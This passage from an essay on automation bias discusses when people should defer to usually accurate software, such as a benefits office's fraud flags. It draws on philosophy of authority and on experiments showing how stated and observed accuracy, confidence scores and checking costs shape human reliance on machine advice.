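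The caseworker faces the same difficulty. Of the 110 flagged claims, 80 (73%) are fraudulent. Suppose that employers' payroll records, which the software did not have, clear 18 of the 30 honest claimants and one of the 80 fraudulent ones, whose employer lied for him. Then 18 of the 19 flagged claimants cleared by their records are honest. If she finds that the records clear a claimant and approves the flag anyway because the software is usually right, she is wrongly relying on the fraud rate among all flagged claims instead of the rate among those cleared by payroll records.

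Payroll records differ from a hunch because the software hasn't already taken them into account and because they point strongly one way. Having more information than the software is not enough by itself to justify overruling it. Grove and Meehl describe a 1943 study by Sarbin in which college counsellors and an equation both predicted students' grades. The equation used only an aptitude score and a school record. The counsellors had those two numbers plus personality scores, interviewers' notes and an interview of their own. The equation did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. Apparently very little of the counsellors' extra information was as informative as a broken leg.

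People may be able to learn to spot the cases where a usually accurate machine is wrong. According to *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found that warnings and endorsements help people adjust AI forecasts for unusual cases.

### Does the verdict replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers disagree about whether people should still weigh their own reasons once an authority has given its verdict. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's directive replaces the reasons on which it should be based, so people should not weigh it alongside them. On his account, an authority is normally legitimate if following it would help someone act on the reasons that apply to them better than working things out alone would. Someone who follows it only when they already agree does no better than they would without it. Raz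 was writing mainly about practical and political authority. Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), applied the idea to belief, so that the fact that an authority believes something replaces a person's other reasons for or against believing it.

Jennifer Lackey objected in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) that people who set aside their own reasons and defer to an authority have no basis for recognising when it says something outrageous. She would treat experts as advisers and weigh their word with the other evidence.

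In an ordinary disagreement with a machine, the two views often lead to the same decision. Suppose the caseworker has a vague feeling that a claimant is honest. Her usual accuracy already reflects feelings like this, so if it is well below the software's on flagged claims, such a feeling should rarely change her decision. She will then usually decide the same way whether she gives the feeling the weight it deserves or ignores it.

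The views give different advice when there is strong evidence such as the payroll records, and Lackey's seems the better guide in such cases. Raz did make an exception for mistakes that are clear without a full review. In his example, exactly one of the numbers in a long sum is a fraction and the total is a whole number, so anyone can see that the total is wrong without adding up the numbers again. But a person can notice this only if she is still looking at the numbers. If every caseworker stops forming her own view, the office also loses a way to find out that the software has got worse.

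### Statistical evidence against an individual

Penalising someone because of a statistic, even a sound one, raises a separate worry. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a Mrs Smith, who crashes while avoiding a taxi weaving across the road. She can't tell which company it belongs to, but six out of ten cabs in town that night belonged to Red Cab, so it is more likely than not that a Red Cab driver caused the accident. Yet it seems wrong for a court to make the company pay on that basis alone. Thomson argued that this is because the market share has no suitable causal connection with the accident. A witness's report of a red cab would have one, because the colour of the cab would have caused the report.

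David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), asked whether the evidence would have been different if the accusation were false. If a green cab had caused the accident, Red Cab's market share would have been the same, but the witness would probably not have reported a red cab. They call this dependence on the truth "sensitivity", which is not the same as a classifier's sensitivity. They argued that the difference matters in practice because if courts punish people for the statistics of their group, obeying the law does little to protect anyone from punishment, so people have less reason to obey it.

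The software's accuracy rate is like the market share, because it is the same whatever this claimant did. The flag itself may be more like the witness, depending on why the software raised it. If it flagged her because her declared earnings don't match her tax records, it probably wouldn't have done so had she been honest, but if it flagged her because of her age and neighbourhood, it would have done so either way. Two programs could flag people for these different reasons and still have the same positive predictive value, so we can't tell from any accuracy figure which kind of flag she received.

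One can object that refusing to act on good statistics means making more mistakes overall. That objection is strong when the action helps the person or burdens them little. A nurse does not wrong a patient by checking him for sepsis because patients like him often develop it. In the benefits office, it seems fair to use a statistical flag to choose which files to open, but much less fair to stop a payment on the basis of the flag alone.

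### Telling reasonable deference from automation bias

From the outside, reasonable deference and automation bias can look identical, since both end with the caseworker approving the flag. The difference lies in why she approved it and what could have changed her mind. Her deference is reasonable if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Is there good evidence that the machine is right more often than she is on cases like this one? For her, that means flagged claims.
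2. Has she looked for clear evidence against the output that the machine did not use, as far as the cost of looking and the harm of a mistake justify?
3. Would she reject the output if she found such evidence?
4. If the decision would penalise someone, is there evidence about what that person did, beyond what people like them tend to do?

The third question comes closest to the definition of automation bias, and Skitka's flight simulator experiment tested it. The students knew they could trust the instruments, so following the aid when it contradicted the instruments could not be reasonable, however good the aid's record was.

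Failing one of the other questions can point to a different fault. A caseworker may be willing to change her mind about any flag but still defer too much because she took the vendor's figure to mean that 95% of flags are right. Giving her the right figure might be enough to fix this. If she has two minutes for each file and never reaches the payroll records, the fault lies mainly with whoever set that limit.

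## Experiments on how stated accuracy changes reliance

To test whether the caseworker would approve fewer flags if the vendor had told her that the software was 70% accurate rather than 95%, an experimenter has to give everyone the same advice and change only the stated accuracy. Comparing two real offices would not settle this, because the office with the higher figure may have better software. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran three experiments of this kind with 3,793 people, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. This work is the source of the claim that a stated percentage alone can make people follow a machine more often.

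### The same advice with five different figures

For the first experiment, Yin and colleagues recruited 1,994 people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read descriptions of 40 real speed dates. Each one covered the two people, what one of them wanted in a partner, and how that person had rated the other on qualities such as intelligence and sincerity. The participant predicted whether that person would want a second date, saw a model's yes-or-no prediction, and could then change their answer.

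The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either no accuracy figure or a statement that the model had been right about 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large data set. Participants who were given a figure saw a reminder of it with every prediction. The figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that achieved them on a test set of 500 people. All four models made the same predictions about the 40 dates in the experiment, and 80% of those predictions were right.

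Yin and colleagues measured reliance in two ways:

- The *agreement fraction* is the share of all final predictions that match the model's.
- The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the model's prediction.

Suppose a participant makes 20 predictions, agrees with the model on 13 of them from the start, and switches to the model's answer on two of the seven disagreements. Her agreement fraction is 15/20, or 75%, and her switch fraction is 2/7, or 29%. Most of the 75% is coincidental agreement, which, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, is not evidence of reliance. The switch fraction leaves these matches out, so it is the better measure here. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) still calls the agreement fraction a widely used indicator.

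Unlike the measures in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), neither fraction separates overreliance from underreliance, so Yin's results show how much people followed the model but not whether they should have.

The stated accuracy clearly affected both measures. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports that participants who saw no accuracy figure ended up agreeing with the model about 75% of the time and switched to its prediction in about 30% of disagreements. Participants told that the model was 60% or 70% accurate behaved much the same, but those told 90% or 95% agreed about 80% of the time. For the participant in the example, that increase would mean giving way on three disagreements instead of two, or one extra prediction in 20.

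Yin and colleagues report the effect as eta squared (η²), the share of the variation among participants that is associated with the stated accuracy they read. It was 0.036 for the agreement fraction and 0.061 for the switch fraction. By a common rule of thumb, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large. Stated accuracy therefore affected reliance, but about 94% of the variation in switching was not associated with it.

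Reliance differed mainly between people told the model was 90% or 95% accurate and people told 60% or 70% or given no figure. Yin and colleagues compared every pair of groups, and 37 of the 39 statistically significant differences were between these two sets of groups. Reliance barely differed between 90% and 95%, even though a 95% accurate model makes half as many errors. The experiment tested no figures between 70% and 90%, so it can't show whether reliance jumps at some point in that range or climbs gradually.

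Paying participants for correct predictions made no detectable difference. Half received a flat $1.50, and the other half also earned ten cents for each correct final prediction, up to $4. This result makes it less likely that people followed the stated accuracy only because they had no reason to care. It is weak evidence about serious decisions, since the worst outcome for anyone was a smaller bonus.

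Yin and colleagues describe a different kind of experiment, by Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, in which people chose between pairs of invented models for predicting whether criminals would reoffend. They generally paid most attention to the size of the training data, who had made the model and its stated accuracy. They less often considered whether the training data were relevant, which Workado's customers needed to know.

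In the first experiment, only 68 of the 1,994 participants (3.4%) did at least as well as the model on the first 20 dates. By the reasoning in the previous section, nearly everyone else would have done better by always adopting the model's answer. The high stated accuracy therefore moved most people towards better predictions, but they still relied on the model too little, so the experiment does not demonstrate overreliance.

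### What changes after feedback

Halfway through, each participant saw their own accuracy on the first 20 dates and the model's, which was always 80%. They did not learn which predictions had been right. Then they made 20 more predictions.

The stated accuracy now had much less effect. Its η² fell from 0.036 to 0.007 for the agreement fraction and from 0.061 to 0.014 for the switch fraction. With nearly 2,000 participants, even these small effects were statistically significant, so He and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the observed accuracy cancelled the effect. But for the agreement fraction, no two groups differed significantly any more, and for the switch fraction, only five pairs did. Four of those pairs compared people who had read 60% with people who had read 90% or 95%.

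After participants learned that the model had scored 80%, the average agreement fraction rose significantly in all ten groups, even among people who had read that its accuracy was 95%. Yin and colleagues suspect that people compared the model's score with their own. To test this, they looked at participants who had scored higher than the model's stated accuracy but lower than 80%. These people would have had reason to trust the model less if they had been comparing themselves with the stated figure, but they switched more often, by 11 to 23 percentage points depending on the group. The analysis was exploratory, and two of its four groups had only 14 and 16 people.

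This looks like the opposite of what Dietvorst and colleagues found, since their participants turned away from a model after seeing it perform. The form of the feedback may explain part of the difference. A model's overall score of 80% looks good beside a participant's own lower score, but watching the model fail on particular cases may not give the same impression. In a simulated factory studied by Yu and colleagues, which Yin and colleagues also describe, a system's failures affected trust more than its successes did. A caseworker who learns about errors one complaint at a time may therefore become more sceptical than one who sees the same record as a percentage.

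The other two experiments varied what people observed.

| Experiment | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy | Effect of stated accuracy before feedback | Effect after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1,994 people) | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Yes | Yes, but smaller |
| Second (757 people) | 60% or 90% | 55% | Yes | None detected |
| Second (757 people) | 60% or 90% | 100% | Yes | Yes |
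| Third (1,042 people) | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Not reported | Yes, at all three levels |

In the third experiment, the model's accuracy differed between groups only in the first half. Everyone saw the same predictions in the second half, so any difference in how often people followed the model then had to come from what they had read or seen earlier. The accuracy people observed strongly affected how often they switched to the model's prediction, whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

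The two results at 55% seem to conflict. In the second experiment, people who had seen the model do badly no longer cared whether its stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. In the third, they still followed a "90%" model more than a "50%" one. Yin and colleagues think this is because the gap between the stated figures was larger, 40 points instead of 30. Their explanation is plausible, particularly because 50% accuracy on a yes-or-no question is no better than random guessing.

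The second and third experiments also differed in the accuracy of the later predictions. In the second, the poor model's later predictions were 55% correct, while in the third, the later predictions were 80% correct for everyone. Participants in the second experiment may therefore have found more of the advice unconvincing. Chance could also have played a part, because each combination of figures had fewer than 200 people, too few to detect a small effect reliably. The safest conclusion is that a high stated accuracy has little influence, and possibly none, on people who have just seen a bad result.

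Whether it was reasonable for participants to give so much weight to 20 predictions depends on the gap between stated and observed accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time on such cases would get 11 or fewer out of 20 right less than once in 10,000 tries, so anyone who reads 90% and then sees 55% should conclude that the stated accuracy does not hold here. Smaller gaps are much weaker evidence. A model with a true accuracy of 80% will get 14 or fewer right (70% or lower) about one time in five. Yin and colleagues warn that people could abandon an accurate model because of an unlucky start.

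### Adding a confidence score

Much software also shows a confidence score for each output, such as "87% likely to be fraud". Unlike an overall accuracy rate, this score could in principle show the caseworker which flags to doubt. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) tested both numbers together in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*.

The 1,224 participants did the speed-dating task with a model whose stated accuracy was 60% or 90% and whose observed accuracy was 55% or 95%. The model's confidence scores were all between 50% and 80% for some participants and between 80% and 100% for others. After each prediction, participants estimated how likely the model was to be right.

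Before feedback, the higher stated accuracy again made people follow the model more, though the effect was modest. Among participants whose model was actually right 55% of the time, a stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised the agreement fraction by 2.9 percentage points and the switch fraction by 5.5. Higher confidence scores raised people's estimates of the model's chance of being right by 7.2 points, compared with 2.7 points for higher stated accuracy, but did not reliably lead people to follow the model more.

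The table shows the effects after feedback in standard deviations, a common scale on which 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

| Measure | Confidence scores: high or low | Stated accuracy: 90% or 60% | Observed accuracy: 95% or 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the predictions are right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement fraction | No clear effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switch fraction | No clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
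| Self-reported trust | No clear effect | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

Observed accuracy affected switching about four times as much as stated accuracy did. The observed figures were 40 points apart and the stated ones only 30, but that can't account for a fourfold difference. Rechkemmer and Yin also found that a higher stated accuracy increased switching only when the observed accuracy was high. This agrees with Yin's second experiment, which used the same two stated figures.

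Participants said that a confident model was more likely to be right, but they followed it no more often than an unconfident one. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. They also suspect that the confidence score anchored participants' answers, since participants had just read one number between 0 and 1 when they had to give another.

Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment does not show that confidence scores are useless, because it did not test whether people can use them to tell a model's stronger predictions from its weaker ones. Each participant saw only high scores or only low ones. In earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, which Rechkemmer and Yin cite, people trusted a model more on the cases where its confidence was higher. For three of the four models in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, the scores were only weakly related to whether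 the predictions were right, so ignoring them did participants little harm.

### A loan aid with a figure of 75%

He et al. did not find that stated accuracy changed reliance. They asked 281 people to accept or reject ten loan applications, with a bonus for each correct decision. Participants decided alone, saw an AI system's recommendation and then decided again. One group saw only the recommendation, another also read that the system was 75% accurate, and a third read that figure with an analogy, such as that the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast.

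Neither the accuracy figure nor the analogies had a significant effect on the agreement fraction, the switch fraction or several finer measures of reliance. The analogies were meant to explain the percentage, because people might follow an accurate system too little if they don't grasp what the figure means. People who were good with numbers did not respond differently from the others. Among those who disliked the analogies, 14 of 57 said the percentage was already clear enough.

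Participants would have benefited from more help. On average they got 52% of the loans right, while the system got seven of the ten right. Their mistakes were about evenly split between accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. Since only three recommendations were wrong, this implies they ended up agreeing with about 80% of the wrong advice and only about two-thirds of the right advice. When they agreed with wrong advice, they had probably often made the same mistake before seeing it.

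The analogies with weather forecasts and vaccines may even have made people's decisions worse. The group that saw them got 48% of the loans right, compared with 55% for the group that saw only the accuracy figure. He et al. suggest that the analogies reminded people that the system could fail. If so, we would expect these participants to have relied on it less, but the measures of reliance showed no significant drop.

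He and colleagues ran a second study, in which 248 people judged 12 loans and saw a different analogy for each set of four. Participants were far more familiar with weather forecasts than with the punctuality of French trains, but relied on the system equally with both analogies. Everyone saw the 75% figure, so the study can't show whether the figure itself affected reliance.

These results contradict Yin's much less than they first appear to. As He and colleagues note, 75% is close to the 60% and 70% that made no difference in the speed-dating experiment either. They chose 75% so that following the system would still carry some risk. Their first study was also designed to detect a moderate effect, and in Yin's first experiment even stated accuracies of up to 95% had a smaller effect than that on the agreement fraction. The study could easily have missed a small effect of stating 75%.

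The researchers attribute the low reliance to people overestimating their skill at judging loans. This is a guess, because the study did not measure how accurate participants thought they were, but other evidence makes it reasonable.

### When disclosure lowers reliance

An accuracy figure can also lead people to rely less on an inaccurate machine. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, using transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s. On the show, three contestants answer questions while claiming to be the same person, and two are lying. The 545 participants each read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. Random guesses would be right 33% of the time. Participants then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them.

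The guesses came from GPT-4, a large language model released in 2023. The researchers selected each participant's five transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of them, an accuracy of 20%, 40% or 60%. Half of the participants learned this figure before choosing. It described exactly the transcripts they saw, unlike a vendor's percentage.

The switch rates below are shares of all transcripts, including those where the person and the AI already agreed, so they are not comparable with Yin's switch fraction.

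| AI's accuracy | Switch rate, accuracy hidden | Switch rate, accuracy disclosed | Change in participants' accuracy, hidden | Change, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | About +10 points | About +10 points |

When people weren't told how accurate an adviser was, they relied on a very poor one about as much as on a decent one. Stating the accuracy had the effect that supporters of disclosure hope for: people relied significantly less on the 20% and 40% advisers, while their reliance on the 60% adviser hardly changed.

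The evidence that disclosure also protected people's accuracy is weaker. The group that wasn't told the adviser was only 20% accurate lost five points of accuracy, a statistically significant drop, while the group that was told had no such loss. But the two groups finished with almost the same accuracy, 26% and 25%. The uninformed group had started about six points higher, a gap that could be due to chance, and fell to the level the other group had held throughout. Bhattacharya and colleagues show convincingly that disclosure changed reliance, but a larger experiment would be needed to establish how much it protects accuracy.

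The researchers also asked participants to estimate how many of the AI's five guesses were right. The typical answer was three, or 60%, whichever adviser the person had. This suggests that disclosing an accuracy of 60% changed nothing because people had already assumed it.

The same idea fits the other experiments. People who saw no figure may have assumed that the speed-dating model was right 60% or 70% of the time, in which case only 90% or 95% would have exceeded their expectations. The loan system's accuracy of 75% may also have been roughly what people expected. If this is right, the effect of a published figure depends on how far it differs from what readers already believe. However, only Bhattacharya and colleagues measured those beliefs. People's beliefs have probably changed since these experiments because AI has become much more capable, so a figure of 90% that impressed people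 in 2019 might now seem ordinary.

Their results also support He's suspicion about overconfidence. Participants with the 60% adviser were on average about 60% confident in their own guesses, but were right only about 37% of the time.

### From online participants to the office

In the previous section's example, the caseworker disagreed with 40 of the 110 flags, and 24 of those 40 claimants were honest. If a higher stated accuracy raised her switch fraction by 5.5 percentage points, as in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, she would approve about two more of the 40 flags. If the increase were 14 points, as in the example based on Yin's first experiment, she would approve about six more. Spread evenly over the 40, these extra approvals would stop payments to between one and three more honest people per 1,000 claims, and to one or two more fraudulent claimants.

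This calculation assumes that the figure makes her accept correct and incorrect flags alike. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of different ways to present advice from a system that was right 75% of the time, offers some support for this assumption. The presentation changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect. A stated accuracy is the same for every claim, so it seems likely to have the same effect.

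The participants in these experiments had little skill at the task. Rechkemmer and Yin's were right about 54% of the time on the first 20 dates, barely better than chance. An experienced fraud investigator has more reason to trust her own judgement, so she might care less about the vendor's figure. She might also care more, because she has to justify her decisions to a supervisor and can easily cite the software's 95% accuracy. We can't tell which from these experiments, and the researchers warn against applying the results to experts or to high-stakes decisions.

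Another difference is feedback, which may make the experiments understate the problem. Participants learned the model's true score within minutes, and the stated figure then influenced them less. A caseworker who approves flags without investigating them never gets such a score, so the larger effects measured before feedback probably predict her behaviour better. Yin and colleagues left open how long people need to notice that a system performs worse than its stated accuracy.

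It is also unclear whether these results apply to language models. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that the reliance studies from around 2020, including Yin's, typically used models that predict a single label. Even in the lie-detection study, GPT-4 essentially just picked one of three contestants. A chatbot usually gives its reasons as well, and readers may judge it by those. In the quiz games of *AI, Take the Wheel*, the features of an explanation that made people trust an answer differed from those that predicted whether it was right. A persuasive explanation could easily outweigh a stated accuracy rate, in either direction.

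These experiments also can't show whether a high stated accuracy could do harm by stopping people from making their own judgement at all. Every participant had to read the evidence and commit to an answer before seeing the machine's advice, so the experiments measure how people weigh that advice against a judgement they have already made. The caseworker, by contrast, sees the flag first and doesn't have to open the file.

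## Why people check a reliable machine less

Whether the caseworker opens the file depends partly on what else she has to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiments on this. Forty people flew a simple flight simulator in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves.

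For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the routine had missed. But when monitoring was their only task, people noticed these misses very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

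So the participants could do the monitoring, but they apparently did it badly when they also had to handle the steering and fuel and the routine seemed to be working without their help. This doesn't contradict Bainbridge's point that attention to a display that rarely changes lapses after about half an hour, because no session lasted longer than that.

People stop watching a machine whose performance never changes. The 1993 experiments showed this, and their constant condition included a routine that was steadily poor. A system that is right 99% of the time has little room to vary, so it will usually have this effect, but a steadily mediocre one might have it too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) concludes, roughly, that users become more complacent as a machine becomes more accurate. It bases this on a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more errors with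 automation that was constantly very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. That comparison changes both the level of accuracy and its steadiness, so it doesn't separate their effects.

In Skitka's flight simulator experiment, students with an automated aid missed more of the unannounced events than students without one. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) appears to report the same experiment. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treats the result as a warning about modern cockpits.

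Skitka also concludes that the extra omission errors must have come from having the aid, rather than from a general tendency to be complacent, because both groups faced exactly the same events. Skitka adds that people with the aid did modestly better than people without it on the events where it worked properly.

The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. If all events are equally important, a gain of one percentage point on those 88 makes up for a loss of about seven points on the other 12. An aid can therefore make people miss things and still be worth having, though perhaps not if the events it misses are the ones that cause the aircraft to crash.

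### What a check is worth

Checking takes effort, and a sensible person will compare the effort with what it might save. Suppose that a check costs c, that the machine is right with probability a, that the check catches an error with probability d if there is one, and that an uncaught error costs L. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − a) × L. With a check, the total expected cost is c + (1 − a) × (1 − d) × L. Checking therefore pays if

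c < (1 − a) × d × L

Suppose a check costs £20 of staff time and catches half of the errors, and an uncaught error costs £1,000. Checking then saves money only if the machine is wrong more than 4% of the time, so a person who checks only when it saves money stops once the machine's accuracy passes 96%.

| Machine's accuracy | Expected saving from a check | Does the person check? | Final decisions that are wrong | Total expected cost per case |
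|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | £50 | Yes | 5% | £70 |
| 95.5% | £22.50 | Yes | 2.25% | £42.50 |
| 96.5% | £17.50 | No | 3.5% | £35 |
| 97.75% | £11.25 | No | 2.25% | £22.50 |
| 99% | £5 | No | 1% | £10 |

When the machine's accuracy improves from 95.5% to 96.5%, the share of wrong final decisions rises from 2.25% to 3.5%. The machine has to reach 97.75% before the office makes as few mistakes as it did at 95.5%. In a real office, people would stop checking at different levels of accuracy, so errors would probably rise gradually instead of all at once.

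When the person stops checking, more errors get through, but the total cost per case falls from £42.50 to £35 because the time saved is worth more than the extra errors cost. If the numbers in the formula are right and cover everyone's losses, the office should want the person to stop checking.

A caseworker may skip worthwhile checks if she overestimates how often the machine's flags are right. About 73% of the flags in the benefits office are right, so checking a flagged claim saves an average of 0.273 × 0.5 × £1,000, or about £136. If she thinks 95% are right, she will estimate the saving at £25. She would then skip a check that takes £50 of her time, even though it saves nearly three times that.

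She may also leave out losses that fall on other people. A wrongly stopped payment costs the claimant £1,000, but suppose she faces only an awkward complaint, which she would pay £100 to avoid. A check is then worth less than £14 to her, so she won't spend £20 on it even if she knows exactly how many of the flags are wrong.

The formula may also explain the results of the 1993 experiments. A person with nothing else to do gives up very little by watching the gauges, so c is close to zero and watching is worthwhile even if the routine rarely fails. Steering and managing fuel raise c, because looking at the gauges takes attention away from those tasks. The participants presumably didn't do this calculation, but they may have learned from experience that looking was seldom worthwhile.

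Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) study a related problem from the employer's side in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their theoretical model, an organisation decides whether a person or an AI has the final say, and the person decides how much effort to put into finding out which option is better. The organisation may deliberately invest less in making the AI reliable to encourage this effort. The simpler formula above takes the machine's accuracy as given and describes only the point at which a person stops checking.

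### Making disagreement more expensive

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people object less when objecting takes slightly more effort. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers in the US to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Each participant checked ten suggestions. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

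Half of the participants only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right value. This extra work differs slightly from c, since people do it only after they have found an error, but someone who expects to do it has less reason to look for errors.

The participants who had to type in a value corrected fewer suggestions and accepted more of the wrong ones, but they also made fewer needless changes to suggestions that were already right. They were slightly more accurate overall, at 68% compared with 66%, though the two groups' accuracy did not differ in a statistical model that accounted for age, attitudes and other characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to change suggestions, whether the suggestions were right or wrong.

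Reluctance to overrule a machine that is usually right could help, since most objections to its decisions would be mistaken. But it would do more harm than good if the few errors left uncorrected were much more serious than the needless corrections it prevented.

A bonus had no consistent effect. Half of the participants could win 75 pence by finishing in the top 10% for accuracy, but that averages 7.5 pence each, so it hardly raised the cost of an error. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already trying as hard as they could.

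The kind of error made a much larger difference. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category in the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot.

Putting these rates into the formula as d shows that, as the machine becomes more accurate, the errors people are worst at catching are the first they have reason to stop looking for. With c still at £20 and L at £1,000, checking is worthwhile until the machine is about 97.6% accurate if all its errors are swapped digits, but only until about 93.5% if they are all errors about the rules.

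Beck and colleagues also made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong. This had no clear effect on how people handled the remaining seven. A model's early record mattered a great deal in Yin's speed-dating experiments, but Yin's participants saw the model's score. Beck's participants could learn that the AI had started badly only by noticing its errors. Likewise, a caseworker who misses the first bad flags can't learn from them that the system makes mistakes.

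Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with favourable attitudes accepted more of the wrong suggestions and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also made more needless changes. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, which favoured sceptics, so the result doesn't show that they are better reviewers in general. With a machine that is right 95% of the time, their needless changes could easily outnumber the extra errors they catch.

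### Rare errors are harder to spot

The formula treats d as fixed, but people also get worse at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for a target object, as a security officer searches X-rays of luggage. People missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They seem to give up on each image sooner when they rarely find anything.

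When a person checks a machine, the targets are its errors, which become rarer as the machine improves. If this rarity lowers d, the chance of catching an error, from 0.5 to 0.35 in the example above, checking stops being worthwhile at about 94.3% accuracy instead of 96%. The two effects reinforce each other, since checking is less worthwhile when it catches fewer errors.

But rarity alone needn't increase the number of errors that get through. At Wolfe's rates, people searching 1,000 images would miss about 35 targets if 500 of the images contained one, and about 3 if only 10 did. The share missed rises from about 7% to 30%, but the total falls. In the earlier example, a better machine led to more errors because people stopped checking altogether.

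More than a quarter of the caseworker's flags are wrong, so wrong flags are not rare in the way Wolfe's targets were. Rarity would matter more to someone reviewing the 890 claims the software did not flag, because only 20 of those are fraudulent.

### Who feels responsible

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to announce, and just as likely to follow its directions when other information contradicted them. If crew members checked independently, a second person should reduce the number of missed problems. For example, two people who each miss 40% of the problems should together miss only 16%.

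Each member may have looked less carefully because the other was there. Or the automated aid may have led both of them to look in the same places, so that the second person added little. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first involves shared responsibility. Either way, an office that requires a second signature shouldn't assume that the second person will catch errors the first one missed.

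Training about automation bias reduced commission errors in the same experiment, but not omission errors. This makes sense because a person who receives a recommendation has something to doubt, while nothing prompts her to look for a problem the machine didn't flag.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied accountability among professional pilots who flew simulated flights in cockpits with computer displays. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors.

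The researchers found this second pattern only when they reexamined the data afterwards, and it doesn't show that feeling responsible makes people check. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check. In the formula, telling someone she is accountable raises L only if she believes she will bear some of the loss.

### When people look and still follow the machine

A caseworker who opens the file may still look at the payslips without taking them in. Some of the pilots seem to have done something similar, because when they described their decisions they were likely to "remember" seeing signs they had expected but that had never appeared. A reviewer who sincerely reports that she checked everything may therefore be wrong.

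Someone who takes in all the evidence may still weigh it differently after seeing the machine's answer. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which the first piece of information tends to pull later judgements towards it. *Stuck on Suggestions* measured anchoring in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again, this time seeing estimates from a working AI program. The program was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

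In their second estimates, the experts gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier figure a weight of 0.55. An expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at roughly 29%. Poor AI estimates influenced the experts less, but still had some effect.

It would be wrong to call all of this bias.

The experts moved slightly less than halfway towards the AI's estimates. Moving halfway is sensible when the advice is independent and as good as one's own estimate. Someone who can't tell the AI's good estimates from its bad ones will move towards both.

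### Wrong advice to professionals

Most research on reliance tested novices, so studies of professionals are particularly useful. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong recommendations significantly reduced radiologists' accuracy at every level of experience. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the computer.

In the pathology study, an estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold, because a genetic test needs enough tumour cells to work. In 67 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, the expert moved across that threshold to agree with the AI. The AI corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and turned a correct judgement into a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases are about 7% of all the judgements. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, earlier medical studies found rates between 6% and 11%.

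By this count, the AI did more harm than good, but the experts' estimates became more accurate on average. Their average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Both results can be true because the count excludes every improvement that doesn't cross the 25% threshold. Which result matters more depends on how the doctor will use the estimate.

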